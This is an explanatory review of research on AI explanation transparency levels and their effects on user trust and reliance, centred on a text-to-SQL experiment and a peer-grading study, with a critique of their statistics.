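# How much an AI system should explain: effects of transparency levels on reliance, trust and performance over time

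## What a transparency level is, and how reliance and trust are measured

Explainable AI research looks for ways to show people how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrived at its output. People often receive this output, such as a diagnosis, a price estimate or the answer to a question, as advice and must decide whether to act on it. Designers can choose how much to show them, from one number next to the answer to each step that led to it. Researchers study this choice by giving groups of people the same kind of advice with different amounts of explanation, then comparing which advice they accept and what they think of the system.

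Algorithm transparency is how much of a system's decision process an explanation shows the user. A transparency level is one step on a scale of this amount, usually low, medium or high. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (Rai, Weiland and colleagues, 2024) defines its levels this way for an experiment on a model that answers questions from a database. Most experiments on the subject have a similar design.

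Some researchers define transparency by its effect on the user instead. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, list several such definitions, including the "understandability and predictability of a system". This definition is awkward for an experiment because an explanation that nobody understood would not count as transparent, so researchers could not test whether transparency sometimes confuses people. They can test this if they define transparency by the amount of information the system gives.

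### Amount, kind and effort

Moving up a transparency level usually changes the kind of information people get as well as the amount. Suppose a model advises a bank clerk to refuse a loan. A confidence score tells the clerk how sure the model is, say 87 per cent, but gives no reason. A feature attribution marks the parts of the input that most affected the output, such as the applicant's two missed payments. A step-by-step account goes through the decision in order, from the records the model used to the rule it applied to them and the result. Rai and colleagues build their low, medium and high levels from these kinds of information, and each level adds a new kind to everything in the level below. If one group does better than another, we therefore cannot tell from this design whether the amount or the kind of information was responsible.

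Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the transparency scale. Tatasciore and colleagues treat confidence information as separate from transparency because it expresses statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into how the system works. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, the low transparency level consists only of a confidence score. Two groups labelled "low transparency" may therefore have seen quite different things, so comparisons across studies have to be based on what participants saw on the screen.

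Explanations also take effort to read, and people learn nothing from the ones they skip. Rai and colleagues describe earlier work by Narayanan and colleagues, who made explanations longer or added new concepts to them. People took longer to respond, but their accuracy in checking the model's decisions did not change significantly. Rai's own participants also spent more time on the most detailed explanations. More information doesn't always take more effort, though, since a good chart can hold more than a paragraph and take less time to read.

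A longer explanation may not show more of the system's process. Many explanations are post-hoc justifications, which a system produces after its answer and which need not reflect how it reached that answer. This matters more for judging whether explanations deserve belief than for studying what people do with them, but the two are easy to confuse.

### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance. Much of this research builds on Lee and See's (2004) review of how people come to depend on automated systems. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which with AI advice means accepting or rejecting what the system recommends.

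Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the last step. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The operator's self-confidence and workload also affect reliance. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

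*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) reports an experiment in which explanations affected reliance but made no significant difference to trust scores, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. The 380 participants estimated rents for six flats, saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and then set a final price. Some also saw a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to be different for the recommendation to change. People who saw this explanation moved further towards the recommendation than people who saw none when the advice was to lower the price, but not when it was to raise the price.

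Lee and See's larger concern is appropriate reliance, and they describe people who relied on automation too much and others who relied on it too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. For advice, the matching terms are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

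Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that higher trust "is not inherently desirable". The important measure is trust calibration, the match between a user's trust and how well the system performs. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and a fluent explanation persuades its users that it is right 90 per cent of the time, the explanation has raised their trust but made its calibration worse.

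Calibration on average is not enough. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. A user who knows that the model is right six times in ten is well calibrated overall but may not know which four answers are wrong. Explanations accompany single answers, so they would have to improve this finer kind of trust.

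### Two questionnaires

Trust includes both a person's general tendency to trust machines, called dispositional trust, and the view they form of one system by using it, called learned trust. Lee and See, drawing on research on trust between people, report that the general tendency matters most when a situation is ambiguous and matters less as a relationship goes on.

Rai and colleagues measure the dispositional layer with Merritt and colleagues' Propensity to Trust questionnaire. People rate six statements, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A high score doesn't indicate gullibility. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a related scale, for complacency about automation, detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per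 cent for low scorers.

To measure learned trust, Rai and colleagues use the Jian trust scale, also called the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a particular system, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements are favourable, and the other five concern deception, suspicion and harm. To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings for those five before averaging. Rai and colleagues gave the scale before and after use. The first rating can only record what people expected, because they had not yet learned anything about the system, so a fall between the two ratings may only mean that their expectations were too high.

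The scale does respond to what it should. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed either well or badly. Scores were clearly higher for the good performer in all three cases, and they predicted whether people said they would follow the system. (Saying so is an intention, one link short of behaviour.)

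There is less support for combining the answers into a single score. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people and found that the answers fitted two dimensions, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single dimension running from distrust to trust. A person can finish an experiment both more confident in a system and more wary of it, and an average over the 12 items would then show little change.

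### Counting good and bad acceptances

Reliance is easier to measure than trust because it can be counted from people's decisions, but the obvious counts are misleading. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and eight reported the share of advice people agreed with. Neither measure distinguishes accepting right advice from accepting wrong advice.

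Reliance can be measured with two rates. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the user accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects. Subtracting the correct rejection rate from one gives the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts.

Take an invented model that is right in 60 of 100 cases, and two users who judge every answer.

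| | User A | User B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 54 | 42 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 30 | 18 | 40 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Correct rejection rate | 25% | 55% | 0% |
| Cases judged correctly (of 100) | 64 | 64 | 60 |

The two users are equally accurate. A correctly accepts 54 answers and correctly rejects 10, while B correctly accepts 42 and correctly rejects 22. But A also accepts 30 wrong answers and B only 18, so A over-relies far more. B is more cautious, but rejects 18 right answers to A's six. Which user is safer to work with depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Agreement is no better a guide, because it can match the model's accuracy even when the user accepts many wrong answers. B agrees with the model in 60 cases, exactly as many as the model gets right, but the model is wrong in 18 of those 60.

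To pull apart how well people discriminate and how readily they accept, researchers borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a rate into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The formulas are based on the idea that the user finds each piece of advice more or less convincing and accepts it if it passes some threshold. Right advice is a little more convincing on average. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the bell curves for right and wrong advice, and it is zero for a user who cannot tell them apart. Response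 bias, c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means the user leans towards accepting advice.

For user A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.75) is 0.67, which gives a d′ of 0.61 and a c of −0.98. For user B, d′ is 0.65 and c is −0.20. The two users discriminate about equally well and differ almost entirely in their threshold. If an explanation turned people like B into people like A, it would have made them more likely to follow the system without improving their ability to discriminate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses from following a system too often or too seldom and losses from failing to tell the cases apart.

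The formulas don't give finite values for a user who accepts every right answer or none of the wrong ones, because z is infinite at rates of 1 and 0. Tatasciore and colleagues use a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases.

The last column of the table is the baseline for any such study. Rai and colleagues point out that a person who accepts everything scores exactly the model's accuracy, P, and a person who rejects everything scores 1 − P. Users A and B got only four more cases in a hundred right than they would have by accepting everything. At their level of sensitivity, no threshold would have raised their score much above 65.

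People can also fall below the baseline, and a stronger lean towards accepting advice would then help them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on AI advice. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people working without it were right 51 per cent of the time. Participants lost accuracy by taking too little of the AI's advice. A negative c therefore helps when the system is more accurate than the user and does harm when the user is more accurate.

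Unlike the table above, Berger and colleagues count only the cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed, because a person who already had the same answer has not relied on anything. This difference matters when comparing studies. Suppose user B would have reached 30 of those 42 right answers alone. Among the 30 right answers with which B at first disagreed, B accepted 12, so the hit rate drops from 70 to 40 per cent. Across the ten datasets, people mostly kept their own answers when the AI disagreed. They adopted correct advice in only 34 per cent of these cases and rejected incorrect advice in 80 per cent. The stricter count requires a first answer from the user, and 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis collected one. It cannot be used when users could not produce an answer unaided, as with people who cannot write a database query.

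When advice is a number, people can follow it part of the way, so reliance is usually measured by weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves from their first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the recommendation. If someone would ask $1,000 for a flat, the system recommends $1,170 and they settle on $1,085, the weight is 0.5. Adopting the advice fully gives 1, ignoring it gives 0, and a negative value means the person moved away from it. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so a high weight can be sensible or foolish. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance*, the average weight was 0.69, although the recommendation was the participant's own first estimate, raised or lowered by a random 10 to 20 per cent.

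## Three levels of explanation for a database question-answering model

Getting information out of a database usually means writing a query in SQL (Structured Query Language), which most people who need the information cannot do. A text-to-SQL system takes a question in ordinary English, writes and runs the query, and returns the result. Rai and colleagues chose this task for their experiment on transparency levels partly because the likely users of such a system, such as school administrators, could not check the query by reading it.

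They also wanted a harder task than those in most earlier experiments, where a model picked one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a piece of text. With a short list, designers can show an argument for each label and let the user choose the most convincing one. A text-to-SQL model could write any of an unlimited number of queries, so the user sees one answer with one explanation and no alternatives to compare.

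The model was T5-base, a small open-source language model that the researchers trained further on Spider, a standard collection of English questions with matching SQL queries. Its execution accuracy, the share of questions for which its query returned the same result as the reference query, was 57.9 per cent. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that two different queries can return the same result by coincidence, so this measure counts some wrong queries as right.

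### What each group saw

All participants saw the question and the result that the model's query had returned. They could also open a view of the database showing its tables, columns and a few sample records. The researchers showed only a sample because people cannot read through a large database in practice, so participants often could not look up the answer themselves. An explanation appeared below the result and differed between the groups.

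One question was "Return the name of the airport with code 'AKO'." A correct query is `SELECT airportname FROM airports WHERE airportcode = "AKO"`.

The low group saw only a confidence score. A language model writes a query one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The score is the average probability of the tokens that ended up in the query:

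C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens in the query and each c is the probability of one token, given the tokens before it.

The medium group saw the same score plus a feature attribution, which highlighted the words in the question that most affected the query. In the airport example these were "name", "airport", "code" and "AKO". The highlighting method, LERG-S, builds on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among the players. LERG-S treats the words of the question as the players and gives a word credit if the model's output becomes less probable without it.

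The high group also saw the query broken into steps in plain English. The query takes all the records in the airports table, keeps those whose airport code is "AKO", and returns the airport name. The steps came with views of the database as the query worked through it, an idea the researchers borrowed from *DIY* (Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021), a tool for trying out a query on a small part of the database. Each step except the choice of table also had its own confidence score and highlighted words. The choice of table had neither because the researchers produced the descriptions from a simplified form of SQL that has no separate clause for it.

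These explanations differ in whether they could expose a mistake. Suppose the model had mixed up two columns and looked for an airport named "AKO" in order to return its code. The highlighted words could well be the same four, because the model would still have used all of them. But the step-by-step account would now contain a line about keeping the records whose airport *name* is "AKO", and a careful reader could catch the mistake there without knowing any SQL. There was good reason, then, to expect the high group to be better at spotting errors. (The steps describe what the query does. Why the model wrote that query is a separate question, and the highlighting gives only a hint of the answer.)

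### How the experiment ran

The participants were undergraduates with no programming background who took part online for course credit. Of the 115 who responded, 18 did not finish, which left 97 people aged 18 to 41. Participants were randomly assigned to an explanation level, and the final groups had 30 people at the low level, 32 at medium and 35 at high.

All participants first completed the Propensity to Trust questionnaire and the Jian trust scale. They then judged whether the model's prediction was correct on ten practice questions and 30 test questions. After each judgement, a pop-up message immediately showed the correct one. At the end, they completed the Jian scale again and could write comments.

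The model was right on 17 of the 30 test questions, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 56.7 per cent. Eleven questions were easy by Spider's standard, nine medium, seven hard and three extra hard. The standard depends on how many keywords and clauses the reference query has, which may not match how hard the answer is for a person to judge.

Two features of this design affect what the results can show. The feedback made learning easier than it would be in practice, where an administrator who queries a database isn't told whether the answer was right. Also, every group received an explanation, so the experiment can compare the levels with each other but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation. Some of the participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may have come from the question, the result and the sample records alone.

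### More acceptance, no better judgement

Rai and colleagues report the hit rate, correct rejection rate, total accuracy and viewing time for each group. The other rows below follow from their figures.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (17 right predictions) | 68.8% | 68.6% | 72.8% |
| Correct rejection rate (13 wrong predictions) | 49.5% | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Total accuracy | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
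| Share of all predictions accepted | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| Viewing time per question | 17 s | 18 s | 36 s |

The acceptance row shows the share of all 30 predictions, right and wrong, that each group accepted. Members of the high group accepted on average 12.4 of the 17 right predictions (72.8 per cent) and 7.1 of the 13 wrong ones (54.7 per cent), for a total of 19.5 of 30, or 65 per cent. Members of the low group accepted 11.7 right predictions and 6.6 wrong ones, for a total of 18.3 of 30, or 61 per cent.

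The high group therefore accepted about one more prediction in 30 than the others, and that extra prediction was almost as likely to be wrong as right. The most detailed explanation made people somewhat more willing to accept the model's answers, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was practically the same at all three levels.

Over-reliance was highest in the group that saw the most explanation, which was not what the project set out to find. CCI's *Calibrating Trust in Human-Machine Interactions with Algorithm Transparency*, a project description from the Virginia research initiative that funded the work, presents transparency as a promising way to help people spot problems and so reduce over-trust.

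The shift in acceptance is small, though. The high group differs from each of the others by about four percentage points, and the standard error of that difference would be about two points if all judgements were independent. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The sensitivity figures come from group averages, which understate how well a typical person discriminated if some participants accepted nearly everything and others very little. The table is best read as good evidence that the high level brought no large gain in discernment, and as weaker evidence that it raised acceptance.

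The shift could not have shown up in total accuracy. With a d′ of 0.48 and a model that is right 57 per cent of the time, even a user with the ideal threshold would judge only about 61 per cent of cases correctly, and all three groups were already within about a point of that limit. To reach 75 per cent, they would have needed a d′ of roughly 1.3, nearly three times theirs. The average participant got about 18 judgements right, one more than someone who accepted every answer would have.

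The table gives little support for the paper's description of the medium level as striking "a good balance" between less reliance at the low level and more at the high level. On the measures of reliance, the low and medium groups behaved alike, and the high group was slightly more accepting. The medium group accepted the same share of predictions as the low group, and its correct rejection rate, though between the other two, was only a point away from the low group's. It also had the lowest hit rate and the lowest total accuracy of the three.

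### What the extra time bought

Participants given high-level explanations spent 36 seconds on each question, about twice as long as those given low-level (17 seconds) or medium-level (18 seconds) explanations. Over the 30 test questions, the high group spent 18 minutes, about nine and a half more than the low group. The high group's total accuracy was 0.4 of a percentage point higher, which amounts to about an eighth of one additional correct judgement.

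Rai and colleagues checked whether the explanations helped people who read them carefully, since an average could hide such a benefit. They sorted the judgements by viewing time into two-second intervals and calculated the accuracy in each. In the medium and high groups, longer viewing went with higher accuracy, most strongly on the hard and extra-hard questions. They conclude that the explanations work but that people must take the time to understand them.

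That is possible, but the participants chose how long to spend. The students who took longest may have been the most conscientious, or the best at this kind of task, and might have done better with any explanation. An experimenter would have to set the viewing time to tell these two possibilities apart.

In the low group, by contrast, longer viewing was associated with lower accuracy. These participants had nothing more to read after the first second. The researchers suspect that they made up their own ways of judging the answer, which took time and did not work well. Participants may also have spent longer on the questions that puzzled them most.

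The results by difficulty don't favour one level either. The low group did best on the easy and extra-hard questions. The high group did best on those in between, but far worse than the other groups on the extra-hard ones. The medium group didn't come first in any category. Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the high group's failure on the extra-hard questions: the long explanations may have been too much to take in, or they may have persuaded people to accept wrong answers. The second fits the shift in acceptance, because the model's error rate was highest on the extra-hard questions, so a tendency to accept its answers would do the most harm there. But the same tendency should have helped the high group on the easy questions, where the model was most often right, and the low group did better on those. There were only three extra-hard questions, so one persuasive wrong answer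 could account for much of the difference.

Comments from the high group were mixed. One participant found it complicated to tell which results were correct with "some of the very long steps to read through". Another called the survey educational. Both may be accurate, because people can learn how a query works from a step-by-step account without getting better at noticing when it is the wrong query.

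As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest giving people related questions to check against. Someone who asks for the professors in a department who are over 56 could also ask for the names and ages of all its professors, and see whether the two answers agree. None of the three levels gave users a second result to compare with the first. The researchers did not test the idea. Comparing answers would catch mistakes that the model makes on only one of the questions, but if the model had misunderstood which column holds the ages, both answers could be wrong in the same way.

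### A confidence score above 95 per cent

The confidence score, which seems the most modest explanation possible and takes only a second to read, was badly misleading in this experiment. Every score was above 95 per cent, including those for wrong answers, while the model was right 57 per cent of the time.

Neural networks are often overconfident, but averaging the token probabilities also inflates the score. A query is wrong if a single important token is wrong, yet one uncertain token has little effect on the average. Suppose a model gives 11 of a query's 12 tokens a probability of almost 1 and the last, a column name, a probability of 0.55. The average is (11 × 1.00 + 0.55) / 12, or 96 per cent, but the probability of the whole query, the product of the 12 values, is 55 per cent. Most tokens in an SQL query are easy to predict because the grammar requires them or because they repeat a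 word from the question, so they raise the average whether or not the query is right.

Participants noticed that the confidence scores were too high. One remarked that the system had been "99.99% certain, but was actually incorrect", and another, from the low group, found it hard to rely on the system without already knowing the answer. The low group accepted only 61 per cent of predictions, far fewer than scores above 95 per cent would have warranted. They probably learned to discount the scores from the feedback after each question. People who use such a system without feedback would have no comparable way to find out that its scores are 40 points too high.

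The score gave users some information, because it was somewhat lower on the extra-hard questions than on the easy ones. Rai and colleagues think this is why the low group did best on both. If so, participants had learned to treat 96 per cent as a warning and 99.9 per cent as reassurance. That is a hard distinction for users to learn, and a designer could instead rescale the score so that answers marked 60 per cent are right about 60 per cent of the time. Researchers had already worked on methods for doing this with text-to-SQL models, but the experiment did not use one.

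The misleading score affected more than the low group, because all three levels included it. Someone in the medium group who saw sensible words highlighted next to "98 per cent" had two reasons to accept, neither of which had much to do with whether the query was right. The high group also saw a score for each step, which could in principle have made a doubtful step stand out, but their sensitivity was no better. Because the overall score was always shown, the low level is not a neutral baseline, and the experiment cannot show how well highlighted words or step-by-step accounts would work alone or with a trustworthy score.

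### Whether the medium group learned

The paper's most distinctive claim is that the medium level lets users improve with practice. Rai and colleagues averaged each group's accuracy at each position in the sequence of 30 test questions, then fitted a straight line through the averages. The line sloped upwards for the medium group, but downwards for the low group, the high group and all participants combined.

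The researchers attribute this to engagement. They suggest that tired or confused participants stopped paying attention to explanations that held too little or too much, while the medium group gradually learned to use theirs. The viewing times fit this account, since over the 30 questions the medium group spent more and more time on each one and the other two groups spent less. An earlier experiment on peer grading in an online course had also suggested that a medium amount of explanation works best, so the idea had some support before this study.

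But the paper reports no significance test for the trends, and the data are noisy enough to need one. Each average for the medium group rests on 32 yes-or-no judgements. At an accuracy of about 60 per cent, such an average has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points, so it will jump up and down a good deal even if nobody learns anything. Fitting a line through 30 of them smooths out much of the noise but leaves an uncertainty of about five points in the change from the first question to the last. In other words, if the experiment were repeated many times with people who never improved, about a third of the lines would still rise or fall by more than five points. (This assumes that each person got the questions in a different random order. With a shared order, a run of hard questions near the end would bend the lines as well.)

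The pattern across the groups could also be due to chance. If no group really changed, each line would be as likely to slope up as down, and three experiments in eight would show one rising line and two falling ones. A convincing case for the medium level would need a test of whether its slope differs from the other two, and the paper doesn't report one.

Rai and colleagues also grouped the participants by their general tendency to trust machines: 14 scored low, 14 scored high and 69 fell in between. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. When the researchers plotted it over time, only the middle group improved, and they conclude that people should start from a normal level of trust. But a line through averages of 14 people is even less stable than a line through averages of 32. The pattern is also odd because accuracy fell for the participants as a whole. If the 69 in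 the middle group improved, the other 28 must have got worse more than twice as fast. Fatigue might do that to a few people, but it would be strange for it to affect everyone with a high or low score.

The rise in the medium group's viewing time is harder to dismiss, because it is a separate measurement that supports the same conclusion. It is less clear what viewing time measures. The medium explanation was one number and a few highlighted words, which no one needs longer to read on the thirtieth question than on the first. Participants may have become more engaged, opening the database view more often or thinking harder about whether the answer was plausible, but they may also have been paying less attention. The fall in the other groups' viewing time does not by itself mean that they had given up, because people get faster at most tasks as they get better at them.

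Highlighted words can reveal that a model ignored part of a question. After 20 examples, a user in the medium group might notice that queries tend to be wrong when an important word, such as "not" or "oldest", stays unmarked. People could plausibly learn this when they get feedback after every answer. If the group did learn it, the effect was too small to show in its overall results, because its sensitivity over the whole test was the lowest of the three groups. The claim that a medium level of explanation helps people improve is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger experiment.

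### The fall in trust

Scores on the Jian scale fell in all three groups between the first and last ratings, and least in the medium group. Rai and colleagues count this in favour of the medium level. They argue that participants realised they had trusted the model too much and corrected themselves, and that the medium explanations were reasonable enough to keep the correction moderate.

A small fall in trust is a good result only if trust was about right to begin with, and the first rating just recorded participants' expectations. They then watched the model get 13 of 30 test questions wrong, often with a confidence of 98 or 99 per cent, so a large loss of trust would be sensible. The group whose trust fell least may have judged the model most accurately, or it may have been the slowest to notice how bad the model was.

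We cannot tell which from the 1-to-7 scale, because no point on it corresponds to being right 57 per cent of the time. To measure trust calibration, the researchers would have needed to ask a question with a checkable answer, such as how many of the next ten predictions the participant expected to be correct.

A comment from one participant in the medium group suggests that the explanations may have limited the loss of trust by making wrong answers seem convincing: "The AI was often wrong but still convincing, which is concerning." The highlighted words were usually sensible even when the query was wrong, so they could make a wrong query look almost right. This participant noticed the problem, but others may not have.

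The medium group lost less trust in the model than the low group did, but both groups accepted 61 per cent of its predictions.

### How the findings carry over to a stronger model

The researchers deliberately chose a weak model, T5-base. They describe its "mediocre performance" as an advantage because it gave them a balanced set of right and wrong predictions. The correct rejection rate can only be measured on wrong answers, and a model that was nearly always right would have produced few of them.

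Text-to-SQL systems have since become far more accurate. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIUS-SQL*, report 91.2 per cent execution accuracy on Spider's test questions for a system that generates many candidate queries, repairs the faulty ones and chooses among the results. In their tests, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 88.0 per cent with a single attempt. The 57.9 per cent for T5-base comes from a different set of Spider questions, so the comparison is approximate. Even small open models do well after further training, and the best that Su and colleagues tested reached 82.2 per cent.

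Text-to-SQL systems tend to make more errors on harder benchmarks. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that the leading system, a text-to-SQL product built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.0 per cent on BIRD, which has larger databases and messier data. The top score on the leaderboard for XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is 90.3. That benchmark uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns.

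These benchmark scores are uncertain because the reference answers contain many mistakes. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 52.8 per cent of the examples in a standard subset of BIRD and in 62.8 per cent of the Spider 2.0 examples they could check. One question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. A person who rejected a model's answer because it included kindergarten would be right, but feedback based on the reference query would mark the rejection as a mistake. Jin and Zhu did not examine the original Spider questions, so it is unclear whether participants in the transparency experiment received wrong feedback of this kind.

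Users' caution would be less useful with a more accurate model. If a model were right 91.2 per cent of the time and people treated it as these students treated theirs, accepting 70 per cent of its right answers and rejecting 48 per cent of its wrong ones, they would judge about 68 per cent of cases correctly. Accepting every answer would raise that to 91 per cent. They would surely accept more once they saw how often the model was right, and the greater readiness to accept answers that came with the high-level explanation would be an improvement for a model like this. But it would not help them catch the remaining errors. A set of 30 questions would contain fewer than three wrong answers, so users would get little practice at recognising them.

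## Three levels of explanation for grades in an online course

The database experiment only weakly supported the idea that a medium amount of explanation works best. The usual source for that idea is a study of grades, Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). Learners in the study received a grade from an algorithm and read different amounts about how the algorithm had worked. The paper recommended "not too little and not too much" transparency.

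### From a classroom dispute to an experiment

The idea for the study came from a large university class on human-computer interaction. Each teaching assistant graded all the homework for one group of students, and students with a strict grader noticed that others were getting higher marks. The instructor reassured them by promising to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor announced the original grades along with the corrected ones.

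Kizilcec identified three levels of transparency in this episode: no explanation, a description of the procedure, and the procedure plus the data. To test them where grades mattered, Kizilcec used a Coursera course in which learners graded one another's essays and needed good grades for a certificate. Such courses traditionally take the mean or median of the peer grades. Here an algorithm also estimated how harsh and reliable each grader was, and adjusted the grade to compensate. Similar algorithms had made peer grades 30 per cent more accurate in earlier work. Most learners still believed that their grade was a simple average.

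At the low level, learners read one sentence that gave their grade and described it as the one from their peers. At the medium level, they read that the algorithm had adjusted the grades from their peers for "bias and accuracy". The text also named the statistical method and said that the adjustment corrected for easy and harsh graders. At the high level, learners read the same text and also saw the raw grade from each peer and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

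Of the 120 learners who took part, 17 had not graded their own essay or had submitted it too late. Kizilcec analysed the other 103, of whom 39 were at the low level, 34 at medium and 30 at high. On the page that showed the grade, they answered four questions: how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec measured trust as the average of the four answers, from 0 to 6.

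Learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec knew roughly what they expected. He counted an expectation violation when the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

| Average trust (0 to 6) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower grade than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Gap | 1.16 | −0.02 | 1.12 |

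Disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than other learners did at the low and high levels, but just as much at the medium level. This gap differed significantly between levels (p = 0.035 for the interaction). Average trust did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.42 for the main effect of transparency), so a designer who looked only at the averages would have seen no reason to prefer one level.

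The result doesn't depend on the cutoff Kizilcec used for disappointment. The further a grade fell below the learner's own estimate, the lower the learner's trust under low transparency (r = −0.59) and high transparency (r = −0.55). There was no such relationship under medium transparency.

### How solid the peak is

Among disappointed learners, trust was 0.70 points higher at the medium level of transparency than at the low level. Among everyone else it was 0.48 points lower, and the gap between the two groups closed. The usual summary, that explaining the procedure restored the disappointed learners' trust, accounts for only about three-fifths of that change. Kizilcec treats the other learners as unaffected by transparency, and in groups this small their 0.48-point difference could well be due to chance, but the 0.70-point difference could be due to chance almost as easily.

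Kizilcec compared disappointed learners with satisfied ones at each level, but did not report a test of one level against another. The published figures allow a rough test, since they imply that about 21 learners at the low level and 14 at the high level were disappointed. If half of the medium group was disappointed, the medium level's advantage over the high level among these learners would be just significant (p of about 0.03), and its advantage over the low level would fall just short (p of about 0.07). The peak at the medium level therefore rests on about 50 people, and the evidence is weaker for the comparison that matters more to most designers, between explaining the procedure and explaining nothing.

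Two of the four questions are also awkward measures of trust in an algorithm. One asked how well learners understood the grading, which the medium text explained directly. The other asked about their peers, and a learner who reads that software has corrected for biased peer graders might reasonably trust the software more and the graders less. Averaging the answers would hide both changes.

Kizilcec measured trust once, at most minutes after learners saw their grades, and gave them no advice to accept or reject. The experiment therefore has no hit rate or correct rejection rate, and it cannot show whether the trust was deserved. If a learner at the high level saw that three peers had given the same essay very different grades, losing some trust would be a sensible response to that evidence. The medium level would then have kept trust high by leaving the evidence out.

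Popular accounts dropped most of these qualifications. WARC, a marketing publication, reported on a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kartik Hosanagar and Vivian Jair that presented the study to managers. An extract on The Living Library concludes that "users will not trust black box models" but neither need nor want very high transparency. In the experiment, trust was highest among learners who saw only a grade and received about the grade they expected. Kizilcec did not ask the learners how much explanation they wanted.

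### Disappointment, procedure and grievance

Kizilcec explains the pattern using theories of attention. People whose expectations are met rely on general impressions and don't study the information in front of them. An unpleasant surprise makes people look for a reason, so an explanation mainly affects those who are disappointed. Interviews in *EUCA* (2021), a project on explanations for non-experts, fit this account. Some participants were willing to look no further when a prediction matched what they expected, and one said they might "not even waste my time" on explanations. A few wanted reasons anyway, including one who was estimating a house price and wanted points to use against a buyer who complained that it was too high.

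What disappointed learners found at the medium level was a fair procedure. Procedural justice theory holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they consider the process behind it just. At the high level, Kizilcec suggests, the raw grades drew attention away from the process and back to the outcome, as they had in the classroom. Another possibility is that the extra figures were confusing, and learners at the high level did rate their understanding lower than those at the medium level. (Kizilcec adds that some may have found it easier to say that they didn't understand the grading than to accept the grade.)

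The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the medium level described only the process, while the high level added figures about the learner's own result. To test whether people can have too much procedural explanation, Kizilcec would have needed a group that read a longer account of the algorithm without seeing the raw grades. A group that saw the raw grades but no account of the algorithm would have shown whether the grades were the problem.

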